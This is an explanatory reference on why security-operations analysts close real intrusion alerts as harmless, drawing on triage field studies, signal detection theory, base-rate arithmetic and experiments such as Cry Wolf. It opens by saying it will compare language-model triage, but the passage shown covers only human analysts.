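# Why Security Analysts Close Real Alerts as Harmless, and Whether Language Models Do the Same

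## How security alerts are triaged and closed as harmless

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that watches an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for intrusions and responds to them. Some organisations run their own SOC, while others pay an outside provider that watches several customers at once. The team works mostly from alerts, which are messages from detection tools that an event matched a rule or looked abnormal. Most alerts turn out to concern ordinary activity, but someone still has to look at them. This first look is called triage. The analyst either closes the alert as needing no action or escalates it to a more experienced colleague, who investigates further.

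Sometimes an analyst reads an alert about a real intrusion, finds an ordinary explanation and closes it. The intruder can then carry on more easily, because the one person who had a reason to investigate has stopped. Software built on language models now does part of this triage and can make the same mistake.

### One alert from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a script starts on a file server at 2:10 on a Tuesday morning. It runs in PowerShell, the scripting tool built into Windows, under an administrator's account, and its command is encoded, so a person can't read it at a glance. Administrators encode commands to keep punctuation intact, but intruders do it to hide. The organisation has a detection rule for encoded PowerShell run from a privileged account outside working hours, so an alert appears in its SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs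 and alerts from across the organisation for analysts to search.

A first-line or "tier-1" analyst, usually in a junior role, picks up the alert. At the commercial SOC observed in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025), the first-line analysts were interns from cybersecurity master's programmes, with two weeks of training and about three months of experience. The paper sorts the information an analyst can look up into four kinds: whether the rule matters for this customer, what other alerts surround this one, what the machine was doing, and what evidence there is about the attacker and the attack's success. For the night script, the analyst reads the rule, searches for other alerts on the same server and account, decodes the command, finds out who owns the account and what the server is for, and checks whether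 the script contacted an outside address. If it did, the analyst can look up the address in a public reputation service such as VirusTotal.

Few investigations cover all of this. Kersten and colleagues had five analysts think aloud while investigating 200 alerts, 22 from ten staged attacks and 178 from the SOC's real traffic. Two analysts investigated each alert, for a total of 400 investigations. The analysts gathered context about the machine in 97% of investigations, but they looked at the rule's relevance and at neighbouring alerts in only about half. They often remarked that an alert was common, yet only one of the five searched the SIEM to see how often it had fired before. In 24 investigations of harmless alerts, they gave a "404", a web server's reply that a page does not exist, as a direct reason for dismissal. This is partly sensible, because a malicious page that no longer exists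 cannot deliver anything.

Among five interns at one SOC, the median investigation took eight actions when the alert came from an attack and four when it did not. The alerts are grouped by whether they came from an attack, not by the analyst's verdict, so the figures don't show whether analysts work harder before they escalate, or how much work they put into an attack they are about to dismiss. Five interns are also a small group to generalise from.

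Much of the information analysts need to settle an alert is not in the logs. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs, who described judging alerts by what they knew of the organisation. One team saw a flood of unusual network test traffic that the networking staff at the next desks could not explain. It came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about. In another SOC, analysts spent time investigating heavy outgoing connections from a customer to another company before they learned that the customer had just bought that company. This kind of information is harder for an outside provider to get, because it depends on what each customer chooses to share. If the customer is a government body, its network diagrams may be classified and the analyst may never see them.

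In the script example, the analyst finds that the account belongs to a server administrator and that the decoded command copies files to another internal machine. The same rule fired for the same account on two nights last week, and a colleague closed both alerts. The server has no other alerts. After a few minutes, the analyst types "known admin activity" and closes the alert.

Two explanations fit exactly what the analyst saw. The administrator may have moved a backup job to the small hours, or an intruder with the administrator's password may be gathering files to steal, and may already have been doing so last week. The backup explanation is an innocent reading, meaning a harmless explanation that fits everything the analyst has looked at. The hour doesn't rule out an intruder. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs a break-in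 of November 2021 at a supercomputing centre in Illinois, where the attacker got into a database server at 03:42 and was downloading files to it two minutes later.

### What the analyst writes on the closed alert

There are two kinds of harmless alert. One is the false positive, which fires even though the thing it is meant to detect did not happen. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer who sells drop tables, apparently a kind of fold-down side table. Every sale sets off the alarm for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web request, because "drop table" is also the command that deletes a table from a database.

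A benign true positive, which some analysts call a benign trigger, is an alert that correctly detects the activity its rule describes when that activity is legitimate. One analyst complained about rules that detect outdated, vulnerable versions of Java. The rules are right every time, but many companies have a lot of old Java, and some keep it on purpose because an older system needs it. Microsoft's *Alert classification playbooks* give a penetration test, a mock attack that an organisation orders on itself, as the standard example. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts that Yang and colleagues examined.

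Commercial products offer these distinctions as a list of labels. In Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, an analyst who closes an incident (a bundle of related alerts) has to choose one of five labels, and Microsoft recommends adding a comment. Defender XDR, Microsoft's suite for detecting attacks on devices, email and accounts, has a shorter list, which Microsoft defines in its instructions for investigating alerts.

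| What the analyst concludes | Label in Sentinel | Label in Defender XDR |
|---|---|---|
| A real threat | True Positive – suspicious activity | True positive, with a type of threat |
| The event happened and was legitimate | Benign Positive – suspicious but expected | Informational, expected activity |
| The rule was wrong about the event | False Positive – incorrect alert logic, or False Positive – incorrect data | False positive |
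| Impossible to tell | Undetermined | None; the default is "Not set" |

Other vendors use different categories. The managed security company Expel, in its *Investigation Alert and Incident Selections*, offers "Inconclusive" for analysts who lack the evidence to reach a firm conclusion, and several "Suppressed" labels for known benign issues.

Microsoft Sentinel at first let analysts mark a closed incident only as a true or a false positive, and doing so was optional. Microsoft added the benign label when it made the field mandatory. Microsoft's terms are still inconsistent. Defender for Office 365, which protects email, offers only true and false positive. Microsoft's advice on handling false positives in Sentinel lists deliberate security scans among the typical causes, although the company's own definition elsewhere makes a scan that someone really ran a benign true positive. So one SOC's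 "false positive rate" may include benign triggers that another's leaves out.

Benign true positive is the riskiest of the harmless labels. An analyst who picks false positive makes a claim about the event that a colleague can check against the data, for example that the text in a web request was an order for furniture. An analyst who picks benign true positive accepts that the suspicious event took place, and closes the alert because of a belief about who did it and why. Logs record accounts, machines and commands, but they cannot show who was at the keyboard. An incident responder told Alahmadi and colleagues that benign activity "just manifests in the same way as particular malware would", and malicious activity can look benign too. An answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site gives an example of a benign positive in which someone raises their own access rights to deploy a legitimate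 change. An intruder who takes over an account will often want to raise its access rights as well, so the analyst has to judge whether the reason was legitimate.

The analyst may be right that the administrator scheduled the script, but someone else may since have changed what it does. The analyst can test the belief by finding a change ticket for that night or calling the administrator, but either takes longer than typing a comment.

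The benign label does have an advantage, though, because it gives a team reason to keep the rule running. Microsoft's guidance for Defender is that a team will generally not want to see false positives again but should expect "expected activity" alerts to return, because a real attacker may set off the next one. Filing the night script as a false positive would have given the team a small reason to weaken the rule. The case against the label is about what an analyst must know to use it correctly, and how often analysts get it wrong is a separate, empirical question.

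### Who sees a closed alert

Usually nobody reviews an alert after an analyst closes it. Microsoft Defender's queue by default lists only new and in-progress alerts from the last seven days, so a resolved alert disappears from it immediately. The analyst's comment stays in an activity log, which Microsoft suggests consulting during a postmortem, but by then someone has normally already discovered a problem.

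Some alerts are closed without anyone reading them individually. When an analyst resolves an incident in Defender, every linked alert that is still active closes too. Analysts can also classify a batch of similar alerts in one step. To save time, Defender shows how earlier alerts of the same type were resolved.

When security teams check closed alerts, they mostly do it by sampling. Peters and Hencinski (2021) explain in *How to measure SOC quality* that Expel cannot have a second analyst review every investigation, so it inspects a random sample each day. In their example, 500 alerts a day reach an analyst, leading to about 33 deeper investigations and two or three incidents. Reviewers inspect 20 of the 500 alerts, so a wrongly closed alert has a 1 in 25 chance of being reviewed, and the day's work passes if the sample has no more than four defects. Reviewers also focus on whether analysts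 followed the right investigative process, so an investigation that did so but reached the wrong conclusion could well pass.

PwC says reviewers usually sample about 10% of tickets, a figure to treat with some care because the firm offers a software agent that reviews all of them. InfoGuard's *AI Analyses in the SOC* describes a weekly random sample in which the Swiss security provider picks critical cases far more often than minor ones. This is a reasonable use of reviewers' time, but it means that an intrusion that triggered only a low-severity alert is the least likely to be reviewed again.

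An analyst can also have similar incidents closed automatically in future by creating an automation rule from an incident's page in Sentinel. The form already contains the detection rule's name and the accounts or addresses from the incident. According to *Automating Microsoft Sentinel* (Egen, 2025), the action is also preset to close the incidents and label them benign positive. Microsoft's sample comment for such a rule is that the incident came from known administrative activity, which is what the analyst wrote about the night script. The analyst can widen the condition from one address to a whole range.

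Such a rule is an exclusion, a standing exception that stops a detection from reaching anyone when the activity fits a description somebody once judged harmless. In Microsoft Sentinel, a rule made this way expires after 24 hours unless the analyst changes the date, but one made from the general automation page has no expiry by default. Engineers can also write the exception permanently into the detection rule itself, so no incident appears. Microsoft advises combining conditions, such as a specific account and a specific address, to lower the chance of hiding an attack.

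One of the company's own examples shows how the belief gets built into automation. To reduce alerts about logins from unexpected places, a team can have software resolve an alert as legitimate travel if the user has an out-of-office message on and has no high-risk tag. An employee on holiday can meet both conditions while someone else is using their password.

### Four ways to lose a true alert

An attack that triggers no rule never reaches an analyst, which is a detection problem. When a real attack does trigger an alert, called a true alert, the SOC can still lose that alert in four ways.

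Nobody may read it. It sits in the queue with the status "New", or goes out in a batch with others.

An analyst may judge an alert harmless, as with the night script, and label it benign or a false positive. Its record then looks like thousands of others.

An analyst may recognise an attack but close the alert because they think the attack is already contained. For example, antivirus software reports that it deleted a malicious file, and the analyst closes the alert while the intruder who put the file there still has a working password. This mistake is hard to find in the records because Sentinel has no label for a failed attack. The analyst may properly choose "True Positive", and the closure then counts as a success. The SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied had a policy of grouping failed attacks on internet-facing machines with false positives. The policy is defensible because strangers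 probe such machines all the time, but it relies heavily on analysts judging correctly that an attack failed.

Or an analyst may judge the alert real, and the organisation acts on it too late.

Outside accounts of a breach often don't make clear whether analysts never read an alert, acted on it late, or read it and dismissed it. Alahmadi and colleagues write that in the 2013 attack on the retailer Target, the Minneapolis team ignored an alert that staff in Bangalore had escalated. That leaves open whether the Minneapolis team dismissed the alert or never properly considered it. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More staff or better sorting may help with alerts that nobody reads, and faster procedures may help with alerts that people act on late. Neither does much when an analyst reads a true alert but takes the activity for harmless or believes the threat is already over,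 which is the case considered here.

### Seven patterns

The evidence on this error comes from laboratory experiments, interviews, alert logs and breach inquiries, and each uses its own terms. This reference uses its own grouping of seven patterns to compare them and to ask the same questions of language models. The patterns overlap, and the night script shows at least three of them. All of them are habits that usually give the right answer, because most alerts are harmless, which is a large part of why they are hard to break.

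1. Closing because the alert resembles earlier harmless ones. The analyst recognises the rule, the account or the hour and reuses the last verdict, which may itself have been wrong.
2. Closing because a control blocked the event. The analyst treats a blocked connection or a deleted file as the end of the attack, when it may be one failed step among several that worked.
3. Taking an empty search as proof of harmlessness. The analyst looks for further signs of an intrusion and finds none, though the logs may be incomplete or the search may have covered the wrong machine or the wrong hours.
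4. Investigating less before closing than before escalating. An escalation has to convince a colleague, while a closure has to convince only the person making it.
5. Reaching a verdict without finding the cause. The analyst decides that the activity is harmless and never learns who or what started it.
6. Growing less accurate or less suspicious as alerts become more numerous and attacks rarer. These are separate changes, since an analyst can lose the ability to tell attacks from harmless events, or keep it and simply demand more evidence before calling anything an attack.
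7. Turning one closure into a standing exclusion. A single judgement, right or wrong, then decides every later alert that fits the same description, and nobody reads those.

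## What theories of alarm response predict about missed attacks

An analyst may close a real alert because nothing about it looked wrong, or because it looked odd but not odd enough to bother a colleague. Both closures look the same in the SOC's records, but signal detection theory, which radar engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, distinguishes them. Much of the research on rare targets and long watches relies on this theory.

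### Sensitivity and the criterion

Suppose an analyst investigates an alert and gives it a single score for how suspicious it seems. Harmless alerts mostly get low scores and true alerts mostly get high ones, but the scores overlap because some backup jobs look malicious and some intruders look like administrators. In *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) use the example of a commuter who checks the sky to decide whether to cycle or drive, when on some mornings the sky looks the same whether or not it will rain.

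The analyst's sensitivity, d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two hills in standard deviations. A larger d' means the hills overlap less. The criterion is the score at which the analyst starts to escalate. An attack that scores above it is a hit, and one that scores below it is a miss. A harmless alert that scores above it is a false alarm, which here means a wrong escalation. Moving the criterion reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a larger d', which could come from better logs or more skill.

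In a SOC that receives 1,000 alerts a day, 5 of them real attacks, an analyst who catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly escalates 5% of the harmless alerts will escalate an average of 4.5 attacks and about 50 harmless alerts a day, or about 54 in total. If the curves for attacks and harmless alerts are normal with equal width, these two percentages fix d', the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations. The criterion must be 1.645 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve, because 5% of that curve lies above it, and 1.282 below the centre of the attack curve, because 90% of that curve lies above it. Adding the two distances gives a d' of 2.93.

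### Where the criterion should stand

Closing an alert risks a miss, and escalating it risks wasting a colleague's time. The analyst should escalate when the chance of an attack times the cost of a miss exceeds the chance of a harmless event times the cost of a wrong escalation. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of an attack after looking equal the odds before looking multiplied by the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is under an attack than under a harmless event. Putting the two together gives the smallest likelihood ratio that justifies escalating, called beta:

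beta = (harmless share / attack share) × (cost of a wrong escalation / cost of a miss)

Each cost is the difference in value between the wrong outcome and the right one for the same alert. The score that corresponds to beta lies at a distance of ln(beta)/d' from the midpoint between the peaks of the two distributions. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a drug study with monkeys, gives both formulas.

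If the SOC considers one miss as bad as 20 wrong escalations, beta is (995 / 5) × (1 / 20), or 9.95. Its logarithm is 2.30, and dividing by 2.93 gives 0.79, so the criterion belongs 0.79 standard deviations above the midpoint. About 75% of the attack hill and 1.2% of the harmless hill lie above that point. The same analyst would escalate 3.8 attacks and 12 harmless alerts, about 16 a day. The share of attacks missed rises from 10% to 25%, even though the analyst's ability has not changed.

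By the SOC's own prices this is an improvement. Counted in wrong escalations, the day's errors used to cost about 60 and now cost about 37. So a high miss rate alone doesn't show that an analyst is careless or unskilled. The result also depends heavily on the price of a miss, as the same calculation shows for other prices:

| Cost of a miss, in wrong escalations | Best beta | Attacks caught | Alerts escalated per day |
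|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 36% | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 75% | 16 |
| 117 | 1.7 | 90% | 54 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 98% | 185 |

The top row describes an analyst who tries to be right as often as possible and therefore misses almost two attacks in three. Scoring analysts on overall accuracy pushes them towards this behaviour, though few security managers would choose it.

The assumption that a miss costs 20 times as much as a wrong escalation is probably low. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) quotes IBM's figure of $4.88 million for the average cost of a data breach in 2024. If a wrong escalation costs $100 of a senior colleague's time and every miss led to such a breach, the best policy would be to escalate about two thirds of the harmless alerts. Many misses do not lead to a breach, since an intruder may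 set off other alerts later. In practice, the criterion probably depends more on how many escalations senior staff can handle than on any estimate of damage. A team whose senior staff can take 16 cases a day has to act as though a miss cost 20 times as much as a wrong escalation, whatever the true ratio is.

Lynn and colleagues also note that people in experiments do not easily adapt their criterion to the payoffs. An analyst sees on every shift how rare attacks are, but may go years without learning how much harm a missed attack does.

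### Base rates and crying wolf

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to the detection tools themselves. He imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records belong to an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, or about 50 false alarms for every real one.

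Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, repeated the exercise with later figures. He assumed a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of network packets, 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day, and analysts who each clear 12 alerts an hour. The organisation would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. This is a worst case, because it treats each packet as a separate alert, and Erbacher says the problem is milder for data grouped into sessions. More usefully, he writes that people often claim analysts can skip obvious false positives at a glance, but nobody ever validates this. If the claim is wrong, some of the skipped alerts are real.

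Closing an alert is nearly always correct when attacks are this rare. In the example with 16 escalations a day, the analyst closes 984 alerts and is right about 99.9% of them, but misses a quarter of all attacks. A reviewer who rechecked 20 random closures a day would find a wrong one about once every 40 days. Detecting attacks may be harder in real SOCs. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements by Yang and colleagues at one SOC, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, with d' still at 2.93 and a miss still weighted at 20, the best criterion catches only about a quarter of the attacks.

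Beyond his calculations, Axelsson believed that a low share of real alarms would "teach" the security officer to ignore all of them, even when there were few enough to investigate. He said that no experiments on this existed in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and ships. He read these studies as showing that most operators lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false.

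In the cry-wolf effect, false alarms lower people's trust in the source of the alarms, so they respond less to the next one. This differs from a shift in the criterion because the analyst comes to distrust the tool itself. If a SOC adds one very noisy rule and changes nothing else, an analyst who keeps a separate criterion for each rule will treat the other alerts as before, but one who has lost trust in the system will take all of them less seriously. A distrustful analyst may also look at less evidence, which lowers effective sensitivity.

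According to probability matching, people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms turn out to be right. If a rule is right one time in ten, a matching analyst acts on a tenth of its alerts, and an analyst who picks that tenth without regard to the evidence misses nine in ten of the attacks the rule flags. Under signal detection theory, if missing an attack is 20 times as bad as escalating a false alarm, the analyst should escalate whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 1 in 21. Each of this rule's alerts has a 1 in 10 chance of being an attack, so an analyst with no other evidence should escalate all of them.

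The interns whom Kersten and colleagues watched still investigated the harmless alerts they were given, so Axelsson's most pessimistic scenario, in which nobody cares when the alarm sounds, doesn't fit what SOCs do. The base-rate fallacy, which gives his paper its name, is the opposite error, in which people forget how rare attacks are and take each alarm too seriously. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. A newcomer may well start by taking alarms too seriously and drift towards ignoring them.

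### Long watches and rare targets

Psychologists have studied this drift in two settings. In one, people keep watch for a long time. In Mackworth's classic clock test, people watched a clock hand for rare irregular movements and noticed fewer of them as time went on. Researchers have usually interpreted this decline, called the vigilance decrement, as a loss of sensitivity, meaning that a tired observer no longer sees the signal.

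Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) object in *Beyond detection rate* that a falling detection rate cannot by itself show that sensitivity has fallen. A loss of sensitivity lowers detections and raises false alarms, whereas a stricter criterion lowers both. In most vigilance experiments, false alarms are too rare from the start to fall much further, so researchers cannot tell the two explanations apart. A SOC is better placed to do so because it records its wrong escalations and could compare their hourly numbers over shifts with a similar mix of alerts.

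Accuracy would be the wrong thing to track. Ndichu and colleagues define the decline in an analyst's decisions as the drop in classification accuracy since the start of the shift. But when the analyst in the worked example goes from 54 escalations a day to 16, accuracy rises from about 95% to almost 99% while the number of missed attacks more than doubles, so by that definition the analyst has improved. Their evidence of decline over a shift is analysts' own perceptions, which are weak support for a claim about performance.

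Vigilance experiments also differ from triage in that their subjects watch for brief signals, whereas an alert stays on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast with radiology, where an image stays until the radiologist moves on. Screening mammography is also closer to triage in how rare the targets are, with three or four cancers per 1,000 women, against five attacks per 1,000 alerts in the example.

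For searches of this second kind, the main finding is that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on their scale, while sensitivity did not change reliably. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners shifted about as much as novices did.

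The size of that shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests that published results overstate the effect, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the rare-target conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of searches, and few went below 1%, the range in which SOCs operate.

Caruso and colleagues describe a leading account with two thresholds. One is the criterion, the evidence a person needs before calling something a target. The other is the quitting threshold, how long the person searches before answering "nothing there". When targets are rare, the quitting threshold may fall, so that people stop looking sooner. This claim is disputed, and *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects it for dynamic search.

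A related model treats judgement as a walk between two boundaries, "target" and "distractor". In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, low prevalence moves the starting point of the walk towards "distractor". In triage, an analyst would therefore begin each alert close to "harmless" and need little evidence to judge it so. Analysts should then do less work on attacks they close by mistake than on attacks they escalate. The interns took fewer actions on harmless alerts than on attacks, which is consistent with the model but also with the simpler explanation that attacks leave more to look at.

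Whether this applies to a SOC depends on the feedback analysts get. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In two applied tasks without feedback, spotting road hazards and identifying abnormal blood cells, the shift did not reliably appear. In some classification experiments without feedback it reversed, and people began to include cases in the rare category that they had earlier left out. An analyst who works without feedback might therefore become more suspicious as attacks grow rarer.

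A SOC matches neither laboratory condition, because an analyst gets far more feedback on escalations than on closures. At 54 escalations a day, the analyst hears from colleagues that about 50 were harmless, but mostly never learns of the missed attacks. In an experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, Schwark and colleagues falsely told searchers that they had missed targets, and the searchers became more willing to report one. Feedback in a SOC instead consists mostly of false alarms, so analysts more likely adopt a stricter criterion for escalating.

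### Once a first explanation is in hand

During triage, analysts decide which evidence to collect, and confirmation bias can affect those decisions. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for facts that fit the explanation one already has and to read ambiguous facts as support for it.

In the night-script case, the analyst was reassured to learn that the account belonged to an administrator. But the rule fires only for privileged accounts, so the analyst would have learned much the same thing if an intruder had stolen the password. The likelihood ratio is about 1, and the finding barely changes the odds of an attack, although it makes the analyst more confident that the alert is harmless.

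Checking for a change ticket would be a real test of the harmless explanation. Suppose administrators file a ticket for 80% of such jobs, and a ticket happens to match an intruder's script 1% of the time. Finding a ticket then multiplies the odds that the job is harmless by 80, and finding none multiplies the odds of an attack by about 5. Finding no other signs of intrusion is usually weaker evidence of harmlessness than finding a ticket. If the logs would show further traces in just half of real intrusions, an empty search only halves the odds of an attack.

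Confirmation bias lowers an analyst's effective sensitivity, or ability to tell attacks from harmless activity, whereas the rarity of attacks mainly shifts the criterion, or how much evidence the analyst needs before escalating. Confirmation bias does not depend on a long shift or many false alarms, so a rested analyst could show it on the first alert of the day. It could also lead to escalation if the analyst first suspects an attack, but a colleague then checks the result. Experiments on security alerts can separate the two causes by varying the first explanation analysts consider while holding the share of attacks constant.

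### What each theory expects of the seven patterns

| Theory | What changes | Patterns it predicts | Does it need a tired or bored human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal detection and low prevalence | The criterion, and perhaps when the search stops | 1, 4, 5 and the loss of suspicion in 6 | No, only an expectation that attacks are rare |
| Axelsson's arithmetic | The share of alarms that are real | None directly; it gives a motive for 7 | No |
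| Cry-wolf | Trust in the rule or tool | 1, 4 and 6, and a motive for 7 | No, but it needs a memory of earlier alarms |
| Vigilance decrement | Sensitivity or criterion, with time on watch | 6 | Yes |
| Confirmation bias | Which evidence the analyst collects and how the analyst reads it | 2, 3 and 5 | No |

Pattern 2, closing an alert because a control blocked the event, also follows from the formula for beta. An analyst who believes that the block ended the attack sets the cost of a miss near zero, which makes beta so large that even strong evidence of an attack falls short of it. Pattern 7, the standing exclusion, acts as an infinite beta for every alert that fits its description, so no evidence in the alert can reach the threshold.

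Only the vigilance decrement depends on fatigue or boredom. Software that judges each alert separately does not spend hours on watch, so its performance need not decline over a shift. The part of pattern 6 that comes from rarity could still apply, because any judge that must choose between "close" and "escalate" has a criterion, whether from its training or its instructions. The cry-wolf effect requires memory of earlier alerts, which a program that starts afresh with every alert lacks unless its operators show it how analysts closed earlier ones.

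## Experiments on people judging security alerts

Few researchers have tested these theories on security alerts, partly because working analysts are hard to recruit. Most of the experiments vary how rare the attacks are. A few measure how long people stay attentive, and one tests whether a set procedure stops analysts from dismissing alerts too early.

### Cry Wolf

William Roden, a security analyst at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, built Cry Wolf for his master's thesis. It is a web application that shows people simulated alerts and records what they decide. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) describes the application's 73 alerts, all of a type called "impossible travel", in which an account logs in from two cities that nobody could have travelled between in the time. In one true alert, the same user logs in from Seattle and Moscow 1.75 hours apart.

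Each alert shows the cities, the successful and failed logins from each, the type of internet provider, the time between logins and the likelihood that the user was on a VPN, which can make someone appear to be in a different place. The harmless alerts include details that suggest an innocent explanation. In one, the user's phone still connects through a mobile carrier in Miami while the user works in London. A playbook explains how to read the fields and lists typical travel times.

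In autumn 2019, 52 people took the part of a junior analyst. After five practice alerts with answers, each judged 50 alerts, choosing to escalate, not to escalate, or "I don't know". The researchers gave no feedback and did not tell participants how many alerts were true. They discarded one person's data for failing an attention check. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, give the full results for the other 51:

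| | 25 true alerts in 50 | 7 true alerts in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| True alerts escalated, mean (median) | 78% (83%) | 69% (86%) |
| Escalations that were correct (precision), mean (median) | 80% (80%) | 42% (33%) |
| All decisions that were correct, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Minutes for the task, mean (median) | 13.95 (13.44) | 19.25 (18.76) |

Layman and Roden call the first of these measures "sensitivity", but it is a hit rate, not the d' of signal detection theory. The two groups differed reliably in precision and time but not in hit rate, where a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

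Most of the difference in precision arises because true alerts were rarer in the second group. In the first group, true and harmless alerts were equally common, so 80% precision means that people escalated true alerts at four times the rate of harmless ones. The second group saw 7 true alerts for every 43 harmless ones. At the same escalation rates, they would have made 4 × 7/43, or about 0.65, correct escalations for every wrong one, which is a precision of 39%. The second group's median precision was 33% and its mean was 42%. Rarity therefore accounts for 41 of the 47 points lost if we compare medians, and for the whole loss if we compare means.

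Layman and Roden offer psychological explanations instead. One is that people who saw many true alerts learned better when not to escalate. Another comes from a participant in the second group, who escalated doubtful alerts "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". But judging by the averages, this group escalated a smaller share of the harmless alerts it saw than the first group did, about 23% against about 28%. Layman and Roden also suggest that a tool with a 50% false alarm rate would make analysts more accurate, yet the two groups got almost the same share of decisions right. Such a tool would be valuable because it would spare senior staff wasted escalations, but it would do so even if analysts' judgement did not change.

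A rough signal detection calculation from the averages gives a d' of about 1.4 in the first group and 1.2 in the second, with the second group's criterion stricter by a fifth of a standard deviation. The shift is in the direction the low-prevalence effect predicts, but it is small, and it is uncertain because each person in the second group saw only seven true alerts, so one miss lowered their hit rate by 14 percentage points. The lack of feedback may have kept the shift small, as it did in some of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled. Both groups had also practised on five alerts, two of them true, so neither began by expecting attacks to be rare.

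### Problems with the Cry Wolf data

Roden's thesis, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (2019), reports the same sessions, with average times that match to the second decimal place. But in the thesis, the second group saw only two true alerts in 50, not seven, and escalated 98% of them on average. Roden concluded that seeing many false alarms makes analysts better at spotting attacks, because they learn what normal looks like.

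The later papers do not explain the change. Roden and Layman state that their collection holds 30 true and 43 harmless alerts, but the scenarios they list add up to 25 true and 48 harmless, the same numbers as in the thesis. Most likely, the researchers moved five alerts from "harmless" to "true" after the sessions. The averages fit this explanation. If participants escalated about 57% of those five alerts, the hit rate would fall from 98% to 69%, and the share of harmless alerts wrongly escalated would fall from 26% to about 22%, close to the figure implied by the 2023 results.

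If so, the people who saw few attacks missed either almost none of them or nearly a third, depending on how one labels five alerts. It would also mean that Roden, who handled real alerts of this kind at work, first classed five alerts as harmless and later treated them as attacks.

The second group's extra five minutes may also partly reflect who was in it. Layman and Roden write that they assigned participants at random, but Roden admits in the thesis that he accidentally put all 20 students from one information security course in the first group. The second group had most of the volunteers from outside the classes, who took almost 24 minutes on average, compared with an overall average of under 17.

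### Rare attacks in email

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested lower attack rates. Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, depending on the group. According to Roden, there were 30 participants, the attacks were phishing messages or malicious attachments, and people had to catch at least 80% of the attacks in a practice set before they could begin.

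Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each tenfold drop in the rate lowers accuracy by about the same amount. If that held at the far lower rates in a SOC, analysts would do much worse than anyone in the experiment. But the curve is based on only three rates, and the 1% group saw 30 attack emails in total, three for each of its ten people.

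Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox". The better an automated filter removes attacks, the more likely the person reviewing the rest is to miss those that remain. The filter can still reduce the total number of missed attacks. Suppose that 100 attacks arrive and a person catches 90 of them unaided. A filter then blocks 95 of the 100, and the person, now seeing attacks rarely, catches only 70% of the remaining five. The person's miss rate has tripled, but the organisation misses one or two attacks instead of ten. The paradox becomes dangerous when a manager assumes that the person still detects attacks as well as before, or when an intruder floods the queue with harmless events to make real attacks rare.

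Roden attributed the difference from his own result to people's familiarity with email and its risks. Layman and Roden instead think the effect may appear only when attacks are very rare, which fits the lower attack rates in the email study. In both experiments, the people who saw the fewest attacks also took the longest to decide. The theory that rare targets make people stop searching sooner predicts the opposite, though the mixed-up groups in Cry Wolf weaken the evidence from that experiment.

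When attacks are rare, people may also fail to learn what they look like. In an experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012), which Layman and Roden describe, some people trained on simulated alerts of which 52% were attacks, and others on alerts of which 12% were. Everyone then judged the same mix, with 32% attacks. Those who had trained on more attacks caught more of them and raised fewer false alarms, so they were better at telling attacks from harmless events, not just more willing to report them. A junior analyst who has closed thousands of harmless alerts and seen two real attacks may therefore be poorly trained as well as reluctant to report an attack.

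### Time on watch

The most cited vigilance experiment in cyber defence is by McIntire and colleagues. According to *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023), 20 military and civilian cyber defenders each completed four 40-minute sessions. They memorised three suspicious combinations of network address and port, and pressed a button whenever one appeared. At the same time, they watched a graph of network traffic and pressed another button when it crossed a red line. Their performance began to decline in under 20 minutes, and their blinking and pupil size changed as it declined.

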